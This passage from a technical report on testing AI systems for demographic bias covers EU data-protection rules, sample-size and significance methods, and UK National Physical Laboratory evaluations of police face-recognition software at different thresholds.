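A tester should look for labels that do not depend on possibly biased decisions. For a cancer detector, a biopsy result is a better label than a doctor's earlier reading of the scan. If no good label exists, the tester can use several imperfect ones and report the gap between groups for each. Comparing labels can reveal a problem, as it did when Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with illness. Lending and hiring are harder to test because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan or done the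 job well. A test on accepted applicants alone leaves out anyone who was unfairly rejected.

### Whether testing bodies may use sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, known as special categories, unless an exception applies. Van Bekkum notes that these cover four of the six characteristics that the EU's discrimination directives protect: ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Testers can record the other two, age and sex, under the GDPR's ordinary rules, although the test cases may still contain sensitive data, as medical scans do.

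Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since July 2026, creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers and deployers of AI systems, whether high-risk or not. It does not mention notified bodies, measurement institutes, regulators or equality bodies, and the regulation's preamble also refers only to providers and deployers. A hospital can therefore rely on Article 4a to test a system it uses, but an organisation that tests other people's systems cannot.

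Article 4a's conditions would make it a poor basis for a shared test set in any case. Providers and deployers may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must keep the sensitive data secure and record why they needed it. They must not let "other parties" receive or access the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A permanent collection used by several organisations would conflict with the last two conditions.

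The ban on access by other parties also creates a problem for notified bodies. The European Commission's text of Annex VII gives them full access to a provider's data sets when they need it. But if a provider has added ethnicity to its test data under Article 4a, showing that information to a notified body appears to break the ban. Neither provision includes a rule on which takes priority. The notified body could avoid the conflict by using its power to require more tests from the provider. It would specify the test, and the provider would run it and report only the counts for each group. The notified body would receive no sensitive data, but the provider would still choose and hold the test data.

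Testing bodies have to rely on the GDPR's other exceptions. Explicit consent works well for volunteers, but less well for people in an existing archive, who may be impossible to contact, or for job applicants, who may feel unable to refuse. The GDPR also permits the use of sensitive data for substantial public interest, public health (including the safety of medical devices), and research and statistics, but these exceptions generally need a basis in EU or national law. Van Bekkum, who studied the forerunner of Article 4a, knew of no national law that allowed the use of sensitive data to remove bias from AI systems. A government that wants its measurement institute to test for ethnic bias with archived records may therefore have to legislate first.

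A testing body could also use anonymous data, which the GDPR does not cover. Van Bekkum thinks providers may still receive anonymised data from organisations that collected the originals lawfully, such as national statistics offices. A testing body could do the same, or ask a statistics office for group totals. Each total must cover enough people that nobody can identify an individual, which is a problem for the smallest groups.

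The EU could have extended Article 4a to testing bodies when it rewrote the rules in 2026, but the final text covers the companies that build and use AI systems, not the organisations that check them. Much of the pressure was to restrict the exception. The CADE Project's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate* reports that the EU's data protection authorities wanted to limit it to narrowly defined situations with a demonstrably serious risk of harm. Their caution is understandable, since a list of people by ethnicity or religion is dangerous if it leaks.

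### Access to good data

The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 68*, lists notified bodies among those that "should be able to access and use high-quality data sets". According to the recital, shared European data spaces should help, and authorities may also support the supply of data. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a right, so a notified body cannot use it to demand records from a hospital.

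The European Health Data Space is the most developed of these data spaces. It will let organisations apply to a national access body for health records that hospitals and others hold. The regulation allows organisations to use these records to test and evaluate algorithms in medical devices and AI systems, but it classes such testing as scientific research. Only public bodies and those acting on their behalf can get access for regulatory work. A privately owned notified body would therefore probably have to present its test as research, and an access body might not agree that certifying a product counts as research.

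An access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. Once the hospitals deliver the data, the body has up to two months to make them available to the tester. The tester must then work inside a secure computing environment and can take away only results that contain no personal data. This protects patients and helps keep the cases secret, but the system under test has to run inside that environment.

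Patients can opt out of these uses without giving a reason. If members of one ethnic group opt out more often than others, the test will include fewer of them, and those who remain may not be typical of the group. Health records in many European countries do not include ethnicity at all, so access to millions of records may not be enough to test for ethnic bias.

Developers can also apply for the same records to train their systems, so a notified body would have to check that its test cases were not in the developer's training data. Access bodies must publish the permits they issue, which should show who has had access to which records.

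Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, warned in 2025 that good data are so scarce that test sets might overlap with training data, and it called for everyone involved to prioritize practical solutions. It expected the health data space to offer at least a partial solution, but only after the AI Act's rules for medical devices began to apply, which was then due in August 2027. The EU has since postponed those rules to August 2028, but most health data will still not become available until March 2029. Data from clinical trials and data on social and economic circumstances will follow in March 2031.

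### Keeping the test secret and limiting its reuse

Developers may tune their systems to a test they know. Even if nobody leaks any cases, a test set can become less reliable with repeated use, because the developer learns something about the answers from every score.

Suppose a system misses 10% of the relevant cases in one group and 14% in another, and the test contains 500 such cases from each. Chance typically moves the measured gap about 2 points above or below the true gap of 4. A developer could submit 20 versions with the same true gap and publish the one with the smallest measured gap. If the versions made unrelated errors, that gap would average only about 0.2 points, although no version was fairer than the others. Real versions of a system share many errors, so the published gap would be closer to 4 points, but still too small on average.

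The basic protection is to withhold the cases from the developer and run the system on the tester's own computers. This is harder with systems that run only on the developer's servers, because the tester has to send every case there. A contract can forbid the developer to store the cases, but the tester may be unable to check whether the developer complies. The safest course is not to reuse cases in later tests once they have gone to the developer.

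Testers can also limit how often developers submit. The organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week. In 2015 they barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year after its team used about 30 accounts to make some 200 submissions. Testers can go further and give developers only a pass or fail, or rounded figures, until the final report. They should also publish how many versions each developer submitted, so that readers can judge how much luck may have contributed to the result.

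Regularly replacing some of the test cases limits the damage from leaks and repeated scoring. The new cases may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester needs to keep some cases from the previous edition to compare results over time.

It is uncertain how quickly repeated use makes a test set unreliable. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet after years of heavy use of the original. Systems scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder, not to systems being tuned to the old ones. That is reassuring about overall accuracy on tens of thousands of images, but bias tests often depend on a few hundred people in a small group, where chance affects the results more and repeated scoring can do more harm.

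Keeping a test set secret prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels or badly chosen cases. A tester can publish how it collected the cases, how many people it included from each group and how it assigned the labels. It can also let an independent auditor inspect the test set and, if consent and data protection law permit, release cases once it has stopped using them.

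## How many people each group needs

An error rate from a test is an estimate of the system's true rate. If a system wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants, a test of 100 of them might find no errors, or five. Two groups with the same true rate can therefore have different test results, and a test can miss a real gap between groups. Including more people from each group reduces both risks.

### Comparing two error rates

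Testers usually plan for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The significance level is the chance that the test reports a difference when the true rates are equal. Power is the chance that the test detects a true difference of a given size. An approximate formula for the number of people needed is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two true error rates, which the tester has to guess in advance. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 1% and 2%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people per group.

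| True error rates | People needed per group (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 2% and 6% | 370 |
| 10% and 14% | 1,030 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

If the rate is 10% in one group and 14% in the other, a test with 500 cases per group, like the one in the earlier example of repeated submissions, would detect the difference only about half the time.

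Only people who could suffer the error count towards these numbers. In *KAISEN* (2026), a study of bias audits on synthetic patient data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan point out that the sample size for missed cases is the number of sick people in the smaller group, not the size of the group. If 5% of a group has a disease, finding 2,300 patients takes 46,000 people. Real comparisons can use far fewer cases. One comparison of diabetes patients by race in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) used 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other.

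Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales, so a random sample would need about 58,000 people to include 2,300 of them. Almost everyone else would belong to larger groups that already had more than enough people. Testers therefore oversample small groups. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of police software by the UK's measurement institute, 111 of the 401 volunteers, or 28%, were Black. To calculate an overall error rate after oversampling, testers have to weight each group's error rate by its share of the population.

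### When a test finds no errors

A system that makes no errors in a test may still have a true error rate above zero. By the rule of three, if it makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most about 3/n. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide by Mansfield and Wayman, gives the example of 300 trials without an error, for which the upper limit is 1%. The limit is 3/n because a system with that error rate has only about a 5% chance of making no errors in n trials.

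The guide also gives a "rule of 30" for tests that do find errors. A tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured rate. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 trials suggest a true rate between 0.7% and 1.3%. A bias test needs at least 30 errors in each group whose error rate it reports.

### Why many images of one person are not many people

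Both rules assume independent trials. According to the guide, ten samples from each of 100 people do not give the same certainty as one sample from each of 1,000. If software confuses a woman with someone else in one photograph, it is likely to do so in her other photographs, so more pictures of her reveal little about how it performs on other women.

The National Physical Laboratory's result for Black women shows how much group size matters. At one threshold, 9.9% of searches with their photographs produced a false positive, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which gives a range of roughly 5% to 15% for the true rate.

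A rate of 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points has the precision of about 130 independent trials (0.099 × 0.901 / 0.026²). But 60 Black women took part, and if they had an average share of the test's 3,914 searches, they accounted for nearly 600. Had those searches been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 7.5% to 12%. These figures are approximations, but they suggest that each search provided less than a quarter as much information as an independent trial.

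At a stricter threshold, the same software made no false positives. For Black women, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the false positive rate of about 0.5% if every search counts as independent, and 5% if each woman counts once. The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable when it makes no false positives, but the true rates could still differ between groups.

Face comparison creates a further problem, because testers often compare every photograph with every other. Fifty people with five photographs each provide more than 30,000 pairs of different people, and each photograph appears in many of them. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two equally accurate algorithms on data of this size. Three of the six methods they tested for calculating confidence intervals could have led a tester to conclude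 that one algorithm was worse. Fogliato and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, a standard method that also works when errors are rare, adjusted for repeated use of the same people.

Another common method is the bootstrap, in which the tester repeatedly draws random samples from the test's participants, recalculates the error rate for each sample and sees how much it varies. The tester should draw people, not individual results, so that each person's results stay together. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the rules of an industry certification scheme, take this approach, but they also let laboratories count up to four fingers from one person as separate test subjects. That seems generous, because a person with worn fingerprints may have trouble with every finger.

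### Combining sex, ethnicity and age

Testers combine characteristics such as race and sex because a group's average can hide a high error rate in part of the group. The police software's false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

Each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 groups. The National Physical Laboratory had 377 volunteers in its three main ethnic groups, which would be an average of about 16 for each of the 24. Including 2,300 people in each group would take about 55,000 volunteers, and also dividing the groups by whether people have a disability would double that.

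Some groups are too small to analyse even before anyone combines them. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to offer "other" as a choice of gender, but leaves people who choose it out of the analysis by gender because it expects too few of them.

### Testing many groups at once

Each comparison can produce a false alarm. With 24 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no true gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

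The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes. The tester divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so 24 comparisons would each use a level of about 0.2%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but makes real gaps easier to miss. With 2,300 people per group, the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% falls from 80% to about 39%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 4,500 people per group.

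The National Physical Laboratory acknowledged this trade-off and decided its test did not need a correction. Its main analysis made 12 comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below about 0.004. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true rates are equal.) With that correction, the difference in false positives between Black women and Black men (p < 0.001) would still have been significant, but the difference between women and men overall (p = 0.025) would not.

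A tester can also set one margin for all groups. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products that compare a selfie with an identity document. The US General Services Administration recruited the 3,991 participants. The researchers used the bootstrap to find the largest deviation that chance was likely to produce in any group, and called a product inequitable only if a group's error rate fell outside that margin.

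*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) flags possible gaps more permissively, on the grounds that a false flag does less harm than wrongly certifying a system as fair. Its method limits the expected share of flags that are false. With a 10% limit, a tester who flags 20 groups might expect up to about two false flags. This suits a first screening, when someone will investigate every flag. A body that plans to refuse a certificate because of one group's results needs stronger evidence about that group.

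### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

A test may find no statistically significant difference between groups because the system treats them equally, or because the test included too few people. Roy and colleagues note that the printed result looks the same in both cases. The National Physical Laboratory nevertheless considers a system equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant.

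*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) applied this criterion to live face recognition. At the software's default threshold, seven volunteers had false positives, and the imbalance between groups was not statistically significant. Four Black people were among those wrongly flagged, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023). London's police cited the lack of a significant difference when they continued using the system. Professor Pete Fussey considered the sample too small to support their claim, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

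A later study of Essex Police found almost the same pattern but reached a different conclusion. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was about a quarter Black. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". By a rough calculation, chance would produce at least four Black people out of six about 4% of the time in Essex, and at least four out of seven about 10% of the time in the London test. Only the Essex result falls below the 5% significance threshold, but both tests had too few errors to measure the size of a gap.

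If a tester accepts any gap that chance could explain, a smaller test is easier to pass, because the margin allowed for chance depends mainly on the number of people in each group. In the study by Fatima and colleagues, one product wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, with a margin of 4.5 points, so any group with a rate between 6% and 15% counted as equitable. Another wrongly rejected 14.3%, with a margin of 7.9 points, so a group with a 22% rate would have passed.

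The FIDO Alliance instead requires a false rejection rate below 6% for each age, gender and skin tone group. Its *Bias in Biometrics* explains that the scheme uses a fixed limit because a group may contain only about 50 people, and that this limit keeps the risk of a false alarm below 5%. The scheme does not compare the groups with each other, so a product that wrongly rejected 1% of men and 5% of women could pass.

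### Equivalence testing

In an ordinary significance test, a system passes unless the data show a gap. In an equivalence test, the tester fixes the largest acceptable gap in advance, and the system passes only if the data show that the true gap is smaller. Schuirmann introduced the method in drug regulation in 1987 to show that two medicines have nearly the same effect on the body.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) adapts it to bias audits. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and compares it with the limit. The system passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. The confidence level is 90% because the method combines two tests at the 5% level, one for a gap in each direction. The table gives invented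 results for a limit of 2 percentage points.

| 90% interval for the gap, in points | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 5 | No significant difference | Insufficient information |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | Significant difference | Pass |
| 2.5 to 6 | Significant difference | Fail |

In an ordinary test, the first result is the dangerous one, because a reader could take it as proof of fairness even though the true gap might be 5 points.

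A system can need a large test sample to pass. If both groups have a true error rate of 2% and the limit on the gap between groups is 1 percentage point, a tester needs about 3,400 people per group for the system to have an 80% chance of passing. If the true rates are 1.5% and 2%, the tester needs about 8,500 per group, because the true gap is closer to the limit.

Someone still has to choose the limit. Huang and Hooker took theirs from existing rules, including a 5% price difference in a draft Colorado regulation. They compared car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, and every company failed. Areas with mostly minority residents paid $34 to $158 a year more than mostly white areas with comparable risk. The researchers present this as an illustration because the data describe areas, not individual customers.

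A simpler precaution is to report the power of each comparison. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own software for approving medical treatment, treats any comparison with less than 80% power as inconclusive. This is better than counting such a comparison as a pass, but a confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large the gap could be.

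Results near a limit also deserve caution. *Same Model, Different People* reran models under different numerical settings and checked whether they passed a limit of 0.05. The pass-or-fail result changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the limit, and in none of the 43 where it did not.

### Methods for very small groups

Some groups are too small for any significance test to detect bias. Suppose a system refuses half of all applicants. If it refuses all four members of a group, the chance of that happening without bias is 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for groups of different sizes, so a tester can find out beforehand which groups are too small to produce a significant result. For very small groups, it uses Bayesian methods, which give a range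 of plausible rates instead of a yes-or-no result.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines an acceptable gap with a limit on the share of false flags. One of its simulations has 1,000 people in 26 groups, or about 38 per group. The method assumes the groups do not overlap, so a tester who wants results for women, Black people and Black women would need a different method.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy and Dudík, 2024) estimates error rates for overlapping groups with a statistical model that draws on results for related groups. The estimate for older Black women, for example, can use results for older people, Black people and women as well as for the few older Black women in the test. These estimates were considerably more accurate than rates calculated separately for each group, especially for small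 groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) had found similar benefits from a Bayesian version of this idea.

These models can fail when a combination of characteristics has an effect of its own. In the police software test, a model that only added the effects of being Black and being a woman would have underestimated the error rate for Black women and overestimated it for Black men. Herlihy and Dudík can detect such effects by checking how well the model fits the data, but this check is weakest when groups are small. Testers who use these models should therefore publish the raw counts for each group alongside the estimates.

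## Running the test: face recognition as the worked case

Once testers have enough cases, they can run the system on those cases. Face recognition is a good example because NIST and the National Physical Laboratory have published detailed results by group.

### Getting access to the system

Testers have the most control when they run the software on their own computers, as NIST does. Police software is usually designed for an officer to submit one photograph at a time, so the National Physical Laboratory also needed a way to run thousands of searches automatically. NEC, a Japanese supplier, wrote a program for this to the laboratory's specification, as Mansfield describes, and London's police provided the server and the software licence. The program could not handle photographs with several faces, so the testers cropped them, whereas an officer using the normal product would choose the right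 face on screen.

A supplier that writes the test program could, by accident or on purpose, use different settings from the product it sells. A tester can check for this by repeating some of the searches through the product's ordinary interface.

With remote access, the system stays on the developer's servers and the tester sends cases over the internet. This puts the secrecy of the test data at risk, and the developer might update the system during the test. The tester should record the version and the dates, and resubmit some cases at the end to see whether the answers have changed.

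A tester can also visit a site where the system is in use, so that the test includes the real cameras, lighting and settings, along with their problems. Mansfield's team recorded video at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in 33°C heat and the police replaced them with a single camera. The software recognised fewer people with that camera until the testers adjusted its settings.

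Whatever the form of access, the result applies only to the version tested. The National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of the German company Cognitec's software because British police were using that version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the company was already selling version 5.9 and said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. The test of version 5.5 cannot confirm whether they did.

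### Stored images, staged trials and live use

Specialists in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, distinguish three types of test. In a technology evaluation, the tester runs the software on stored images or recordings. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system in a staged setting. An operational evaluation measures the system in real use, with the people it normally processes.

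Stored images allow the fairest comparison of products, because every product is tested on the same cases. They also make it easy to repeat a test at many thresholds. However, tests on stored images miss anything that happens before the software receives an image, such as a short person being hidden behind a taller one.

The laboratory tested live face recognition, in which police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, by filming volunteers on a real street during a police operation. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after each walk so that the testers knew who had passed and when. The testers kept the volunteers off the real watchlist to avoid disrupting the operation, and later replayed the video against their own watchlists. They ignored matches for other passers-by because nobody knew who those people were.

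Even with this design, a difference between groups can come from the conditions in which they were tested. NEC's software recognised people under 21 on 84% of their walks, compared with 93% for people over 42. But most of the young volunteers were police cadets who all came on the most crowded day. On that day, the software recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of their walks and taller people on 91%. Mansfield attributes the lower rate for young people to a combination of age, height and crowding. Spreading each group across all the days would have made these effects easier to separate.

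A staged trial can give a very different result from a test on recordings. The National Physical Laboratory found that software from the Israeli company Corsight recognised people on a watchlist 89% of the time. University of Cambridge researchers sent nearly 200 recruits past Essex Police cameras, and the system identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Essex also used Corsight software, but the police later updated the algorithm, so the two tests may have covered different versions.

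Live use produces much larger numbers of scans. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's announcement that Essex Police had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match after resuming use of its system. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial in which London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match.

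Such totals suggest a low overall false positive rate but are weak evidence about bias. If the 353,000 scans were independent, the rule of three would put the overall rate below about 1 in 118,000. For a group that made up 1% of passers-by, the upper limit would be about 1 in 1,200. The totals also do not show how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised.

### The test of the Police National Database

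British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera or phone, and the software returns the custody photographs that look most similar. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked the National Physical Laboratory to test the software and published the laboratory's report, dated October 2025, that December.

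The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from the 2022 street trials. Most of the volunteers came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. The pictures of each volunteer included a custody-style portrait, phone and camera photographs, and selfies. The software searched a collection of photographs, called a gallery, containing about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's police, with about 30,000 of women and 30,000 of men in each of three groups (Asian, Black and White).

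The laboratory ran two sets of searches. In the first set of 3,513, the gallery included another photograph of the volunteer. The correct match rate is the share of these searches in which the software returned the right person. In the second set of 3,914, the laboratory left the volunteer's photograph out, so anyone the software returned was a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of these searches in which the software returned anyone with a score above the threshold.

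Testers have to decide how to count unusual cases. If the software could not process a photograph, the National Physical Laboratory counted the search as returning nobody. That is an error if the person is in the gallery and a correct result if not. A group whose faces the software often failed to process would therefore appear to have fewer false positives. This had little effect here because only one of the 3,513 searches in the first set failed this way. The laboratory also excluded comparisons between a pair of identical twins from the false positive rate.

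With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more, with almost identical results for every group. But without a threshold, the software also returns its closest matches when the person is not in the gallery, so every such search produces false positives.

### How the threshold decides the result

The laboratory repeated the analysis at five thresholds.

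| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | Correct matches, Black people | False positives, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
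| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The last four columns give false positive rates for each group. At a threshold of 0.9, the software missed the right person in about 13% of searches for Black volunteers and 2% of those for Asian volunteers, a statistically significant difference. A tester who looked only at false positives would find no bias at that threshold. At 0.8, the groups had almost equal rates of correct matches but large differences in false positives. The laboratory judged the differences in false positives at 0.85 too small to be significant, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people.

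The threshold also changes how large the bias seems. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the Home Secretary, repeats the campaign group Liberty's point that at some settings a false positive is 100 times more likely for Asian faces than for White ones. This figure compares false positive rates of 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for White faces at a threshold of 0.8. The White rate has a standard error equal to the rate, which suggests that a single volunteer accounted for it. A false positive for one more White volunteer would have roughly halved the ratio. At a threshold of 0.75, the ratio falls to about 8, but the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 16. The data clearly show a large difference at 0.8, but they do not support a figure as precise as "100 times".

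The Home Office's summary does not give the threshold the police used, but it reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's table, the correct match rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 and below, where false positives also differed most between groups. Normal police use therefore appears to have been among the "limited set of circumstances" in which the summary says the problem occurred. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches.

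A tester should therefore ask for the deployer's threshold before the test and report results at higher and lower thresholds in case the deployer changes it.

### What the test left out

The test measured the software's output and did not cover how the police used it. A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to compare the faces and look for other evidence before anyone acts on a match. Their checks may remove many errors. But the software's false matches are between strangers who look alike, which are the hardest errors for people to spot, and the test cannot show whether operators catch them equally well for every group.

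The pictures were also much better than most pictures from a crime scene. Staff retook photographs that were out of focus or showed closed eyes, and the volunteers' pictures were all taken within the same day or two. Police may try to match a blurred frame from a doorbell camera to a custody photograph that is years old. After his 2023 study, Mansfield suggested further tests with poorer images and older photographs, but the Cognitec test used the same good pictures.

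The laboratory reported results for only three ethnic groups, chosen because they are the largest in the population and in arrest records. Twenty-four volunteers were of mixed or other ethnicity, too few for separate results. The Asian group combined people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds. Such a broad group may hide differences, because in NIST's 2019 study many algorithms had much higher false positive rates for people from East Asia than for people from South Asia.

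### Why false positives rise with the size of the gallery

The real database is about a hundred times as large as the test gallery. Every photograph in a gallery is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. If each photograph has a small chance f of doing so, and the gallery contains N photographs, then:

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N, or about N × f when the result is small

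Suppose f is 1 in 100 million. A search of 180,000 photographs then has about a 0.18% chance of a false positive, which is close to Cognitec's result at 0.85. A search of 19 million photographs has a 17% chance. A threshold that causes almost no false positives in the laboratory could therefore cause many in the real database.

This calculation probably overstates the increase, because it assumes that everyone is equally easy to confuse with a stranger. In Mansfield's study, one volunteer had high scores against five people in the gallery, while most volunteers had none. Adding photographs produces more false matches for the same few people before it affects everyone else.

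The mix of people in the gallery also matters, because the software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnic group. The test gallery contained equal numbers from six groups. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women account for about 1% of arrests in those groups and White men for 69%. If the police database has a similar mix, it holds about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test gallery (roughly 190,000) and over 400 times as many of White men (roughly 13 million). False positives could therefore increase much more for White men than for Black women, making the gap in real searches smaller than in the test.

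Mansfield's estimates for NEC's software suggest that the same software can disadvantage different groups in different places, depending on the watchlist. He used the test results to predict false positive rates for two invented watchlists, each with the mix of people that one police force arrests. At a low threshold of 0.56, the estimated rate on a London watchlist of 10,000 people was 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for White men. On a South Wales watchlist of 1,000, it was less than 1 in 100,000 for Black women and 1 in 32,000 for White men. These estimates are based on very few false matches. The Cognitec report gives no such estimate for the full police database, although the laboratory could have made one with the same method.

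### Who the police search for

When police search for an unknown suspect, a false positive mainly affects the stranger whose photograph the software returns. The number of people affected in each group depends on both the software's errors and whom the police search for, because the strangers it returns usually resemble the suspect.

The National Physical Laboratory calculated both effects at a threshold of 0.7, using the best match from each search for a person who was not in the gallery. When the searches were spread equally across the six groups, Black women made up 37% of the people the software wrongly returned and White men 4%. When the searches matched the mix of people the police arrest, the figures were 9% for Black women and 29% for White men. The report concludes that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

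The conclusion is correct for the total number of people affected, but the second calculation still shows the algorithm's bias. Black women were the subject of about 1% of those searches but made up 9% of the people wrongly returned. White men were the subject of 69% of the searches and made up 29% of the people wrongly returned. A test report should therefore give each group's share of the searches next to its share of the errors.

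### The same volunteers, three other systems

The laboratory has also used data from these volunteers to test software from NEC, Idemia and Corsight. The tests of Cognitec and Idemia searched photographs of the volunteers, while the live tests of NEC and Corsight used the street video. Each gallery or watchlist held about 180,000 custody photographs. Threshold numbers cannot be compared between companies, because each company uses its own scale.

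| System | Test material | Threshold with no false positives | Correct matches at that threshold | Threshold at which false positives differed significantly by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec 5.5 | Photographs | 0.9 | 91.9% | 0.8 |
| Idemia | Photographs | 3,052 to 3,981 | 100% | None found down to 2,010 |
| NEC | Street video | 0.64 | 79% | 0.56 |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | Street video | 63 | 83.1% | 50 |

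Confusing the scales could lead to a serious mistake. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes a complaint by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that Essex Police had promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. That figure came from the test of NEC's software, but Essex used Corsight's.

At 0.56, the lowest threshold tested for NEC's software, 33 volunteers had a false positive on the street video, and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. At 0.64 nobody had a false positive, but the software missed about a fifth of the people it should have recognised.

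The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) adds a numerical limit to the rule from the earlier tests. If a difference is statistically significant, the laboratory checks whether it has consequences, using police guidance that false alerts should usually affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by. At a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 180,000, the false positive rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White people. The laboratory divided these rates by 10 to estimate the effect of a watchlist of 18,000, which gave 0.267% for Black women, or about 1 in 375. It therefore judged the system not equitable at that watchlist size. For a watchlist of 1,800, the laboratory estimated a rate of 0.027% and judged the same software equitable at the same threshold.

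This rule is an improvement because it links the verdict to how the police use the system. But only ten volunteers had a false alert at that threshold, so the rate for Black women is imprecise. Also, a system passes at a threshold of 55 partly because only three volunteers had false alerts, too few to show a significant difference.

The police summary of the test, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, mentions that the laboratory examined thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. It reports that differences were not significant at 55 and 63 but omits the adverse finding at 50. Anyone relying on a summary of a bias test should check the full report for results at every threshold.

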